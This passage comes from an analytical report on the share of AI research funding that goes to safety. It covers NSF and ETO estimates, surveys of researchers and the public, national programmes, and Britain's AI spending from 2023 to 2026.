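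The yearly figures depend on very few grants. If 60 of the 100 grants sampled each year were about AI and all were the same size, interpretability's 2 per cent would be about one grant a year, and privacy research would have grown from no grants to three or four. The five-year averages are more reliable, but in a sample of 300 grants, a true share of 6 per cent could still appear as anything from about 3 to 9 per cent by chance. The Federation asks readers to treat its estimates cautiously.

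The definition of safety makes at least as much difference. Excluding privacy gives a share of about 10 per cent, and counting only robustness gives 6 per cent. Focusing mainly on the risk of losing control of advanced AI would give a lower figure still. The Federation's example of a robustness project keeps an image-recognition model from learning accidental patterns in its training data, which is useful but very different from detecting a scheming agent.

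### Safety's share of AI papers

ETO's definition covers research on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. It includes work on robustness, alignment, bias, explaining models' decisions, and testing and monitoring systems in use. It excludes philosophical arguments about what fairness means and most privacy research, which the Federation counted. It also excludes using AI against dangers from other sources, so METAGENE-1, the wastewater model, probably wouldn't count. ARPA-H's work on correcting faulty medical models probably would.

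By this definition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2 per cent of all AI research. National shares can be quite different. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* describes an earlier ETO count, which put the share at 5 per cent for American authors between 2017 and 2021.

ETO has since extended its data to 2024, and its new figures imply a share of nearly 3 per cent. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, or 21 per cent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts articles on AI in medicine at nearly 200,000, or roughly 10 per cent of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles in total. Dividing 56,000 by two million gives 2.8 per cent. Some of the apparent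 rise from 2 per cent could come from rounding or from improvements ETO has since made to its collection.

According to the same figures, researchers published about three and a half articles on medical uses of AI for every article on safety, and medicine is only one field of application. Some articles belong to both groups, such as studies of bias in diagnostic tools.

Safety's share of published AI research has probably grown since 2024. At the leading machine-learning conferences, safety papers rose from 1.5 per cent of accepted papers in 2023 to about 8 per cent by the summer of 2026, even under a narrower definition that excludes fairness and ordinary reliability. These figures can't be compared directly with ETO's, because the conferences mostly attract people who develop AI methods, while ETO's collection also includes papers by the many doctors and engineers who apply them.

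A goal's share of papers can't substitute for its share of the money either. A theorist can write several papers a year on one salary, while a trial like EDITH costs millions of pounds before its main result is published.

### Public and private money

Stanford HAI has the most complete count of public money for AI, but doesn't separate safety from other purposes. It estimates that the American government put about $20.4 billion into AI between 2013 and 2024, including $15.9 billion in grants. The yearly total rose from about $0.8 billion in 2019 to $5.9 billion in 2024.

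The list of funders gives a rough idea of what the money was for. The health department, which includes the National Institutes of Health, supplied 42 per cent of the grant money in 2024, and NSF 38 per cent. Much of the health money presumably pays for applied research. The Department of Defense accounted for 74 per cent of spending through contracts and similar agreements, which can pay for finished products as well as research.

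Public investment in 2024 was $5.9 billion, about 2 per cent of the $285.9 billion in private investment in 2025. This is a fairer comparison than Stanford HAI's, which sets 12 years of public money against one year of private money. The government's share of research must be larger than 2 per cent, since most of the private money pays for things other than research.

Comparisons between countries are less reliable. Stanford HAI reports $3.7 billion of public AI spending in Europe from 2013 to 2024, including $1.6 billion in Britain and $505 million in Germany. This figure leaves out grants, because European countries don't publish consistent data on them, so it isn't directly comparable with the American total of $20.4 billion, which is more than five times as large. On contracts and similar agreements alone, the United States spent $4.6 billion, only about a quarter more than Europe. Even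 that comparison is uncertain, since many of the European amounts are the maximum allowed under a contract, and buyers may have spent much less.

### Philanthropic money

Philanthropic funding is small compared with these totals but large relative to what governments label as safety spending. In July 2026, Resolution, an AI safety organisation, received a single grant of $160 million, more than 13 times what Open Philanthropy spent on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. Spread over five years, the grant would be $32 million a year, compared with the roughly $20 million NSF was spending on its dedicated programmes for trustworthy AI.

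One donor's decision can change the whole field's yearly total, so an average over several years is a better guide to the funding researchers can rely on. Donors such as Open Philanthropy define AI safety more narrowly than ETO does. Adding their grants to NSF's spending on fairness and privacy would give a poor measure of spending on alignment.

### Programmes in five other places

Canada offers one of the clearest splits. In April 2024 its government announced C$2.4 billion for AI, saying it would secure the country's advantage in the technology and raise productivity. Of this, C$50 million, or 2 per cent, was for a Canadian AI Safety Institute, and C$2 billion was for computing. Safety researchers may also be able to use the computing, so the true share for safety could be higher. Growth is still the usual justification. The *2025 Research 7+ Meeting Report* from NSERC, Canada's main funder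 of science and engineering research, sets out to turn the G7 leaders' commitments on "AI for Prosperity" into a programme of work. It also aims to ensure that AI strengthens science and does not erode it.

India's split is even more lopsided. Its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees, about $1.25 billion, over five years. The slogan was "Making AI in India and Making AI Work for India", so the aims were domestic industry and social benefit. Computing received 44 per cent of the money. The Safe and Trusted AI programme received 0.2 per cent, or about 205 million rupees, which is about one sixty-fifth of the grant to Resolution.

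In October 2025 the European Commission launched a strategy for AI in science, which Stanford HAI describes as intended to strengthen Europe's scientific leadership and competitiveness and help scientists adopt AI. The Commission said it aimed to double yearly AI spending under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, to more than €3 billion, but did not say how much of this was for safety. Safety spending would be difficult to separate anyway, because the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be accurate and robust. A team that wants to turn its research into a lawful medical product therefore has to do some safety work.

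In its 2024 budget, Singapore promised more than S$1 billion over five years for AI computing, skills and industry. The stated aim of its national AI strategy is the public good, at home and abroad. In 2022 the government had put S$50 million into a Digital Trust Centre, which became the country's AI safety institute two years later. These two sums don't show safety's share of spending, because they come from different budgets and the centre also works on tools for sharing data privately. Singapore's influence on safety goes beyond its spending. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), part of an effort to agree on priorities for safety research, has contributors from India's technology ministry, the Chinese company Alibaba and a Chinese state research academy.

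China publishes no comparable total. Its August 2025 AI Plus initiative aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services, with the stated goal of economic and social development. Stanford HAI's count of state-backed AI supercomputers gives an indirect indication of the scale of public investment. China had 85 in 2025, compared with 44 in Europe and Central Asia, 41 in North America and two in South Asia. The count does not measure how much of the supercomputers' time goes to safety research.

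Paper counts give some idea of what the budgets don't show. Researchers at Chinese institutions contributed to 12 per cent of the safety articles that ETO counted for 2019 to 2024, second only to those at American institutions, and their yearly output grew by 365 per cent. The true number is higher, because ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese. India's output grew by 1,481 per cent, to a total of 2,327 articles, far more than a budget share of 0.2 per cent would suggest. Most of these articles were published before the IndiaAI Mission could have funded them.

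A simple total of papers can also mislead because it counts good and bad ones equally. ETO classes the most-cited tenth of each year's safety articles as highly cited. About 14 per cent of Canada's articles are highly cited, compared with only 4 per cent of India's. Singapore, with six million people, has 165 highly cited articles, while India has 100. Citations measure attention, though, which is not the same as usefulness.

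### The Kyoto Vision

On 4 October 2026 the White House announced that the United States and 16 other countries had endorsed a joint statement on AI in research, the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, at a forum in Japan. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) describes the statement's three aims: new kinds of research institution and funding, the use of "Super Intelligence" in science, and support for young scientists. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, not AI far beyond human ability. The countries pledged to give researchers more access to AI tools, data, computing power and laboratories.

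The stated reason is faster discovery, and none of the three aims is to make AI itself safer. Daws (2026), in *17 countries set out AI priorities for government science research*, lists integrity among the subjects the document covers, but in science this usually means honest and reliable research. The document has no budget, and Curry (2026), in *Don't be dazzled by fools' gold*, calls it sensible but rather innocuous, a single page that commits its signatories to nothing specific.

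The list of signatories does not divide countries neatly into two camps. Britain and Singapore signed, and both run safety institutes. Germany, Italy and four other EU members also signed. Canada did not, nor did China and India, which work at least as hard as any other country to spread AI through their economies. A few weeks later, scientists and officials meeting in Beijing adopted their own declaration. Beijing Youth Daily's *中外科学界代表发布《北京科学宣言》* (2026) reports that it included a promise to develop responsible AI to address global challenges. Neither statement itself allocates any funding.

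### The figures together

The table gives the main figures. The safety shares for papers up to 2024, Canada and India are calculations from the published numbers.

| Money or papers | Years | What counts as safety | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF programmes devoted to trustworthy AI | About 2023 | The programme's stated purpose | Nearly $800 million a year for all NSF AI research | 2.5% |
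| NSF computing grants, main purpose | 2018–22 | Robustness, interpretability, fairness, privacy | no figure | 10–15% |
| NSF computing grants, any purpose | 2018–22 | Same | no figure | About 18% |
| AI papers in English | 2018–23 | ETO's broad definition, without most privacy work | About 45,000 on safety | About 2% |
| AI papers in English | 2019–24 | Same | About 56,000 on safety | About 3% |
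| AI projects in 13 public funding databases | 2019 | not separated | Nearly $3.6 billion | no figure |
| US public spending on AI | 2024 | not separated | $5.9 billion | no figure |
| European public contracts for AI | 2013–24 | not separated | $3.7 billion | no figure |
| Private investment in US AI companies | 2025 | not separated | $285.9 billion | no figure |
| Open Philanthropy | 2024 | Technical alignment and oversight | $12 million | All |
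| Grant to Resolution | 2026 | The recipient's purpose | $160 million | All |
| Canada, AI package | 2024 | National safety institute | C$2.4 billion | 2% |
| India, IndiaAI Mission | 2024–29 | Safe and Trusted AI | 103.7 billion rupees | 0.2% |
| EU, Horizon Europe (target) | From 2025 | not separated | Over €3 billion a year | no figure |
| Singapore, AI investment | 2024–29 | not separated | Over S$1 billion | no figure |
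| China, AI Plus | From 2025 | not separated | no figure | no figure |
| Kyoto Vision, 17 countries | 2026 | not mentioned among its aims | no budget | no figure |

### Why a small share doesn't prove underfunding

The 2 per cent figure shows that safety is a small part of AI research, but not what more money for safety would achieve or how fast the field is growing. Many people who want more safety research still quote it as if it settled the matter. ETO counted roughly four times as many safety articles in 2023 as in 2018, yet safety still made up only about 2 per cent of the total because the rest of AI research was growing too.

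The count also misses safety work inside applied projects. Suppose a research council spends £3 million on safety grants and £97 million on applied ones, and the applied teams spend a tenth of their money testing their systems and looking for failures. The official safety share is 3 per cent, but £12.7 million of the £100 million pays for safety work in a broad sense. Such a count would class EDITH as purely applied, despite its assurance work. Companies' safety work is even harder to see, because a safeguard built into a product may never appear in a published paper.

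Paper counts can also overstate safety's share. Ren and colleagues found that many safety tests mostly track general capability, so some papers counted as safety research may report little more than a better model. Each of these adds as much to safety's share as a paper with a method that works.

Safety research can receive a large share of funding and still be underfunded. NSF's 10 to 15 per cent would have satisfied many people who asked for more safety research, but over a third of the trustworthy-AI money in 2022 went to privacy, and little of that would help anyone detect hundreds of AI agents coordinating in secret. Shares are more useful when they cover a single problem, as the Federation's figures for interpretability and robustness do.

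Funders could improve the data by asking applicants for slightly more information. The Federation suggests that NSF ask every applicant for an AI grant to explain how the project contributes to trustworthy AI. If applicants also stated how much of the budget would pay for that work, NSF could count the safety research inside applied grants without guessing from abstracts. Reviewers could then compare the best proposals they had to reject in each field, which would be much better evidence of underfunding than any percentage of total spending.

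## What researchers and the public say they want

Large majorities of both researchers and the public say in surveys that they want more attention to AI safety, but the questions don't cover what other research they would give up for it.

### The 2023 survey of AI authors

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 of the 18,459 people with working email addresses responded (15 per cent). They asked a random subset how much society should prioritise AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", and 70 per cent of the 1,329 who answered wanted it to have more priority.

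Grace and colleagues defined safety research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than improving its abilities. Their examples ranged from research on existential risk to policy research on maximising AI's public benefits, which many people would group with applications. Some respondents also saw an example about bias in AI models, but it made no significant difference to their answers.

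Support had grown since 2016, when 47 per cent of researchers in a similar survey wanted safety to be given more priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) put the figure at 68 per cent, but warned that the surveys had defined safety differently. What counts as "more" also depends on how much priority safety already has. Safety's share of papers at the main machine-learning conferences has grown about fivefold since 2023, so some of those who wanted more then may be satisfied now.

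Researchers can want more safety research without wanting slower progress. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35 per cent chose a slower pace, 27 per cent the current one and 38 per cent a faster one. If the people who answered each question were typical of the whole sample, at least a third of researchers wanted more safety research but did not favour a slower pace.

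More than half of the researchers called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. These views are consistent, because an important problem may be so hard that another year of work, or another pound of funding, achieves little.

### Surveys of experts in 2025

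*Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security by importance and tractability (how much progress more work could make). Both ratings bear on the value of additional work, so they could help a funder divide a safety budget. They don't show how large that budget should be, because the specialists did not compare these areas with applied research. Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and specialists may rate a subject highly because they work on it.

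*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 people about their familiarity with safety research and whether particular arguments changed their minds. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Participants needed only graduate coursework in machine learning or a year of professional experience, so the "experts" include many people who have never studied AI risk. Such surveys can show which arguments persuade people in the field, but not whether those arguments are correct.

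### How samples and wording change the answers

In 2023, 70 per cent of respondents wanted more safety research, but only 15 per cent of those invited replied. If fewer than about 46 per cent of the people who didn't reply shared that view, there would be no majority for it among everyone invited. Grace and colleagues kept their invitation vague so as not to attract only people with strong opinions, and they found no sign of a bias large enough to change the results much. The majority is therefore probably real, though 70 per cent is a rough estimate.

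Estimates of extinction risk are much less robust. Grace and colleagues used three versions of the question to ask different random groups for the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
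| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the group asked about loss of control gave a median estimate twice as high, perhaps because the question described a specific way for the disaster to happen. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. A funder who put these numbers into a model like Jones's would get different budgets depending on the question's wording and whether they used the mean or the median.

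Estimates of timing vary too. Researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the date for every *occupation* at 2116, though the two definitions describe nearly the same event. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million if they had first seen the odds of other unlikely events.

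Different groups can respond differently to the same statement. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in July 2023, compared with about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The surveys differed in timing and setting, so education may not explain the gap.

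### What Americans say

The American public is more cautious about the pace of AI than the researchers were in 2023. AP-NORC, a polling centre, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September 2026 (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8 per cent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said it was developing too fast.

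That result does not seem to depend on forcing undecided people to choose. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 16 per cent said they weren't sure, but 63 per cent still said "too quickly" and only 2 per cent said "too slowly".

Some pollsters have also asked about the trade-offs of putting safety first. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 86 per cent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9 per cent opposed this. In the same poll, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), 81 per cent said safety mattered more than staying at the forefront of AI innovation, while 14 per cent put innovation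 first. When Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development and moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China, about eight in ten chose careful development.

Few people want AI development to end. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 30 per cent said companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, but 47 per cent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a similar preference for slowing over stopping, and optimism about AI's scientific advances. Someone could therefore favour strict rules for AI companies and also want the government to spend more on medical AI.

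Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys to see how much such results depended on wording. Roser left out polls of volunteers because they can be badly wrong. In one, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3 per cent when Pew asked a random sample the same question.

In both polls, more Americans were negative than positive about AI, but the percentages varied with the wording. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37 per cent chose it, while 52 per cent were more concerned than excited and 9 per cent more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac's March poll found that 55 per cent expected more harm than good and 34 per cent expected more good than harm. Either 9 or 34 per cent could therefore be accurately reported as the share of Americans who are positive about AI.

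In September, 73 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But when *The Argument*, a political magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters a few months earlier, only 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). These results are compatible, because people can reasonably worry about a disaster they consider unlikely.

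Only 6 per cent of the same voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain's title goes too far, since a voter who puts prices and healthcare first may still care about AI. But the low figure suggests that politicians could ignore the majority on AI without losing many votes.

### Attitudes in other countries

American opinion is a poor guide to the rest of the world. Gallup found that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of 37 countries, according to Chalfant's *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (2026). Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covered 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to be excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous. Britons are among the more nervous, with 62 per cent saying AI products made them nervous and 29 per cent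 saying they were excited, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*.

People can be excited about AI and still support safety research. Ipsos found that many people felt both excited and nervous. Stanford HAI notes that people in Southeast Asian countries are the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. They may be optimistic partly because they expect someone to control the risks.

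### Why these answers don't set a budget

None of these questions asked anyone to divide a fixed research budget between safety and applications. The 2023 question to researchers came closest, but an answer of "more" doesn't specify how much more. If safety receives 2 per cent of a budget, people who want it to receive 3, 10 or 33 per cent will all answer "more". If 70 per cent of a population answers that way, the median person wants a share above 2 per cent, but it could be 2.5 or 25 per cent. Many respondents also won't know the current share, so some who ask for more may want less than safety already gets.

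The answer "too fast" is even harder to interpret. Someone who gives it might want new laws, less public money for capability research, or more for safety research. They might also want fewer data centres and have no opinion about research.

People who rate priorities separately don't have to choose between them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same about promoting innovation. At least three in ten must therefore have rated both as highly important. A research council with one budget has to disappoint some of those people, and it can't use the poll to decide how to divide the money.

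The questions that force a choice ask people to choose between safety and staying at the forefront of innovation, which is the wrong alternative for deciding what public research to fund. It mostly describes what the leading companies do, not work like EDITH, the breast-screening trial. Nobody asked the 81 per cent who put safety first whether they would cancel such a trial to pay for research on scheming agents.

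A better survey would tell people how a government now divides, say, £100 million between economic applications and safety, describe what the last £10 million buys in each area, and ask whether they would move any money from one to the other. Giving random groups different starting splits would show how much the starting split affects their answers. The results would still depend on how the pollster described the projects, since people would be reluctant to oppose either "finding cancer earlier" or "preventing loss of control".

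Polls offer some guidance on which safety research people would support. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33 per cent about AI agents acting by themselves. Misuse also worried the researchers surveyed in 2023, 86 per cent of whom thought false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. A government that put all its safety money into the alignment of future systems would neglect what many of its citizens fear most. The large majority in favour of independent standards is also an argument for assurance research, because a standard is useless unless someone can test whether a company has met it.

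### How far majorities should decide

The democratic argument for following public opinion is that taxpayers fund the research, and an accident may harm people who never agreed to the experiment, as Hugging Face never agreed to OpenAI's. Some of the questions also have no expert answer. A machine-learning researcher may know better than a bus driver whether a safety method works, but not how many earlier cancer diagnoses are worth giving up for a slightly lower chance of catastrophe. Researchers also have an interest in the outcome because they apply for the grants.

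Expert opinion deserves more weight when the question is whether a project will succeed. Few voters could judge a proposal to monitor hundreds of agents at once. Experts can also be wrong, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers are not unusually good at forecasting. But a reviewer can check whether a proposed test measures what the applicant says it does, even if nobody can predict when human-level AI will arrive.

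Public opinion also changes faster than research. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. If AI safety becomes a partisan cause, a twelve-year programme could lose its funding after one election. Changing the budget with every poll would waste both safety and applied research.

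A sensible division of labour lets the public, through elected governments, decide the broad purposes of research and how much risk is acceptable, while specialists choose the projects. Both should have a say in the size of each budget, because it depends on values and on what research can achieve. Ministers should therefore have to explain a split that goes against a large and stable majority, but a majority for "more" safety research can't justify choosing the one-third share that Bengio and colleagues proposed rather than a tenth.

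Surveys can't include people not yet born. Extinction would prevent them from ever living, which is a reason to give safety more weight than today's voters would choose for their own sake. But future people would also benefit from earlier cures and greater wealth, and anyone can claim to speak for them. Shulman and Thornley's objection to demanding extreme sacrifices from the living also applies here.

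In the United States, current majority opinion and concern for future people both favour caution, so the government could spend more on safety without overriding its voters. The two would conflict more in a country where most people wanted AI sooner and worried little about its risks. That country's government could still fund some safety research, as governments prepare for pandemics when few voters are thinking about them, but it would have to persuade people that the protection was worth giving up some applied projects.

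## Britain's public AI spending, 2023 to 2026

British governments put AI safety first in 2023, growth first in early 2025 and security first in late 2026. Their spending changed less than their stated priorities. The institute that studies dangerous AI survived the growth-led period. UKRI, the main public research funder, has a far larger AI budget but hasn't said how much of it is for safety.

### From safety to growth

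In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. That November, at the time of the Bletchley summit, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which would test advanced models, do basic safety research and share what it learned. Even that year, ministers committed more to computing than to safety, putting £300 million into supercomputers for British researchers and promising Edinburgh a much more expensive one. Labour took office in July 2024 and the next month shelved £1.3 billion of planned computing, including the Edinburgh supercomputer, which it revived in June 2025.

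Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. The government agreed to take forward all 50 of his recommendations, which included a twentyfold increase in public AI computing by 2030 and special zones for data centres. It cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add up to 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Clifford put growth first but did not propose taking money from safety, and he recommended that the government keep expanding the institute and support assurance.

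A month later Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber attacks, and would study criminal uses of AI with the Home Office. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which was a setback for people who, like Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, worry most about present harms. The institute continued its research on losing control of advanced AI.

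Some work on present harms continued elsewhere. UKRI helps fund Bridging Responsible AI Divides, a programme that places researchers in government departments and at Ofcom, the communications regulator. The researchers study AI regulation and safety, intellectual property, and public trust in AI-generated information.

### The Alan Turing Institute turns to defence

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI and data science, changed direction more sharply. In July 2025 Kyle told its chair that the institute should make defence and national security its priority, and that the government might otherwise reconsider the institute's long-term funding. The institute had a five-year, £100 million public grant. That summer it was closing projects on online safety, housing and health inequality.

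This change moved money from one kind of applied research to another. A defence project counts as AI safety research if it protects military AI from sabotage, for instance, but not if it helps analysts read satellite images faster. Public funding probably displaces little private research in either area, because companies would have paid for very little research on health inequality, and Moretti and colleagues found that public defence research tends to attract private money.

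Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reports that a midterm review found "positive progress" at the institute, which some critics had wanted the government to wind down. An institute can become better value for money whatever it studies, so the review doesn't show whether defence was the better purpose.

### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, and further contributions raised the fund to £27 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of this and other outside partners also contributed, so British taxpayers paid less than £21.4 million. About one in 13 applicants succeeded. If the whole fund went to the 60 successful applicants, the average grant would be £450,000.

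For comparison, UKRI has committed £60 million to fundamental AI research, including two new university laboratories. According to SES's *£60m investment backs next generation of UK AI research*, the laboratory led by University College London will look for alternatives to the methods behind most current systems, which need huge amounts of data and computing power. The Oxford-led laboratory will work on systems that learn more effectively and adapt when circumstances change. Both are doing capability research, though methods that need less data and computing power would also let academics study AI without depending on a few large companies.

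Public money may be easier to justify for these laboratories than for capability research in general, because a company that has spent billions on one approach has less reason to look for a replacement. But AI companies want to cut their computing bills and would pay for some of this work themselves.

The Alignment Project's main weakness is that it may not last. A doctoral student who starts on alignment now will need a job in about four years, and the institute said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. A smaller fund that opened every year might attract more people into the field than one large round.

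### UKRI's £1.6 billion

UKRI published its first AI strategy in February 2026 and committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years. This is its largest single area of investment, though only about 4 per cent of the £38.6 billion it will receive from the government over the period. The strategy has six priorities:

- developing AI technology
- using AI in research
- skills
- innovation and adoption
- responsible and trustworthy AI
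- data and computing

UKRI did not divide the £1.6 billion among the six areas, so its strategy is consistent with very different budgets for responsible AI. An equal share would be £267 million, or about £67 million a year. A 2 per cent share, which was safety's approximate share of AI papers up to 2023, would be £8 million a year.

UKRI has listed up to £137 million for AI in science, starting with drug discovery. Together with the cloud computing and the Cambridge supercomputer, this comes to as much as £423 million. None of it is specifically for safety, although safety researchers could use the computers.

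A figure for responsible AI would not include all the safety research either. UKRI wants to develop explainable systems and systems that keep a person involved in decisions, but it lists both under technology development. Most of its goals for responsible AI concern assurance, such as getting tested systems into use in regulated industries by 2031. Charlotte Deane, who is responsible for the programme, mentions alignment and malicious use in her foreword, but UKRI set no specific goal for alignment research.

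UKRI promised that a delivery plan would follow "shortly". UKRI's delivery plan for 2026 to 2027 covers all its research, and the AI section repeats the six priorities without giving a sum for any of them. Under responsible AI, UKRI promises training for small firms and work on international standards. The plan does give sums for other subjects, such as £59 million for new materials and £15 million for offshore wind. According to National Technology News' *UKRI commits £1.6bn in first AI strategy*, final allocations depend on detailed delivery plans, so UKRI may not yet have decided how to split the money between the priorities.

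The £1.6 billion total is hard to interpret. It averages £400 million a year, but Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025) reported that spending on AI research would reach almost £400 million a year only by 2030. The total may include work that UKRI does for the science department. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* (2025) complained that nobody could compare the new allocations with those of earlier years, so it is difficult to tell how much of the total is an increase.

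One of UKRI's targets could work against safety research. For much of its spending on government priorities and company growth, UKRI wants to attract at least £3 of additional investment for every £1 of public money. Projects with a clear commercial future will meet this target most easily, and some of them would have gone ahead without a grant. OpenAI contributed only about 26p to the Alignment Project for every pound from everyone else. A committee that judged proposals mainly by the private money they attracted would tend to reject research on public goods, which most needs public support.

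UKRI's other AI awards mostly fund applications. In October 2026, it announced 20 Turing AI Fellowships on subjects including personalised medicine, clean energy and nuclear safety (UKRI, 2026).

### The October 2026 package

John Healey, the chancellor, announced a package of AI spending on 24 October, four days before his first Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four items under security. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) adds these to the other named sums to get £621 million, a total the government had not published.

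| Item | Sum | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | AI to detect biological threats; surveillance and medicines |
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Tests of AI systems, research, technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | AI agents for cyber defence |
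| **Security items** | **£415m** | |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60m | Investment in British AI companies |
| Research and procurement scheme | £60m | Support for British AI companies |
| Local partnerships | £30m | Help for local businesses and training for workers |
| AI Economics Institute | £23m | Research on AI and the economy |
| Chip-design academy | £18m | Training |
| AI challenge prize | £15m | Prize money |
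| **Other items** | **£206m** | |

The security items make up 67 per cent of the £621 million. The AI Security Institute is the only item whose main purpose is to study AI systems and their dangers, and its £120 million is 19 per cent of the total. Of the remaining £295 million for security, at least £230 million pays for using AI against biological and cyber threats. The other £65 million goes to strengthening disease surveillance and developing medicines for dangerous pathogens.

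Figures in between are also defensible. Counting the biosecurity laboratory as protection against AI misuse adds its £100 million to the institute's money and gives 35 per cent, though the laboratory would be just as useful against a natural outbreak.

People who accept Vitalik Buterin's case for defensive technology, or Narayanan and Kapoor's for resilience, would probably count all four items as safety spending. Someone mainly worried about losing control of advanced AI would count only the £120 million, and perhaps not all of that, since it also pays for tests of what people could do with a model. The two groups could therefore agree on every sum in the table but disagree about whether safety received most of the money.

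Koopman (2026) reported in *Budget 2026* that the Budget added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls, and £24 million for cyber security in public services. These two items bring the list to £685 million. They raise security's share to 70 per cent and the share spent on dangerous AI systems themselves, counting the new unit, to 23 per cent. Koopman puts the whole package at over £700 million, so the list is still incomplete.

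A single announcement can also make safety look like a higher priority than it is. In June the government launched a £200 million fund for AI skills and adoption, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (2026). In August it offered AI start-ups £100 million through a competition, according to HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). If neither sum overlaps with the October list, adding them to the £621 million lowers the security share to 45 per cent and the institute's to 13 per cent. Including UKRI's £1.6 billion would reduce both shares much further, unless a large part of it is for safety.

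Much of the October money doesn't pay for research. The Sovereign AI Fund buys stakes in companies, and the vulnerability centre will run a service. Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, reports that the fund already had £500 million and will also invest in robotics and manufacturing. These investments may replace private ones if the companies are promising enough to attract other investors, but the government could get its money back if the companies succeed.

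The biosecurity laboratory will be an independent non-profit body. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million of support in computing, credits for using their models, and technical help, which could be worth twice the government's own contribution. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, because the price of using a model includes a profit margin. The laboratory will also depend on both companies, whose models might help someone design a pathogen. It should be able to publish findings that embarrass them without losing access.

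### Whether growth depends on resilience

HM Treasury argued that Britain will realise the economic opportunities of AI "only" if its infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand AI-enabled threats. It also expected the package to reassure investors and encourage firms to adopt AI.

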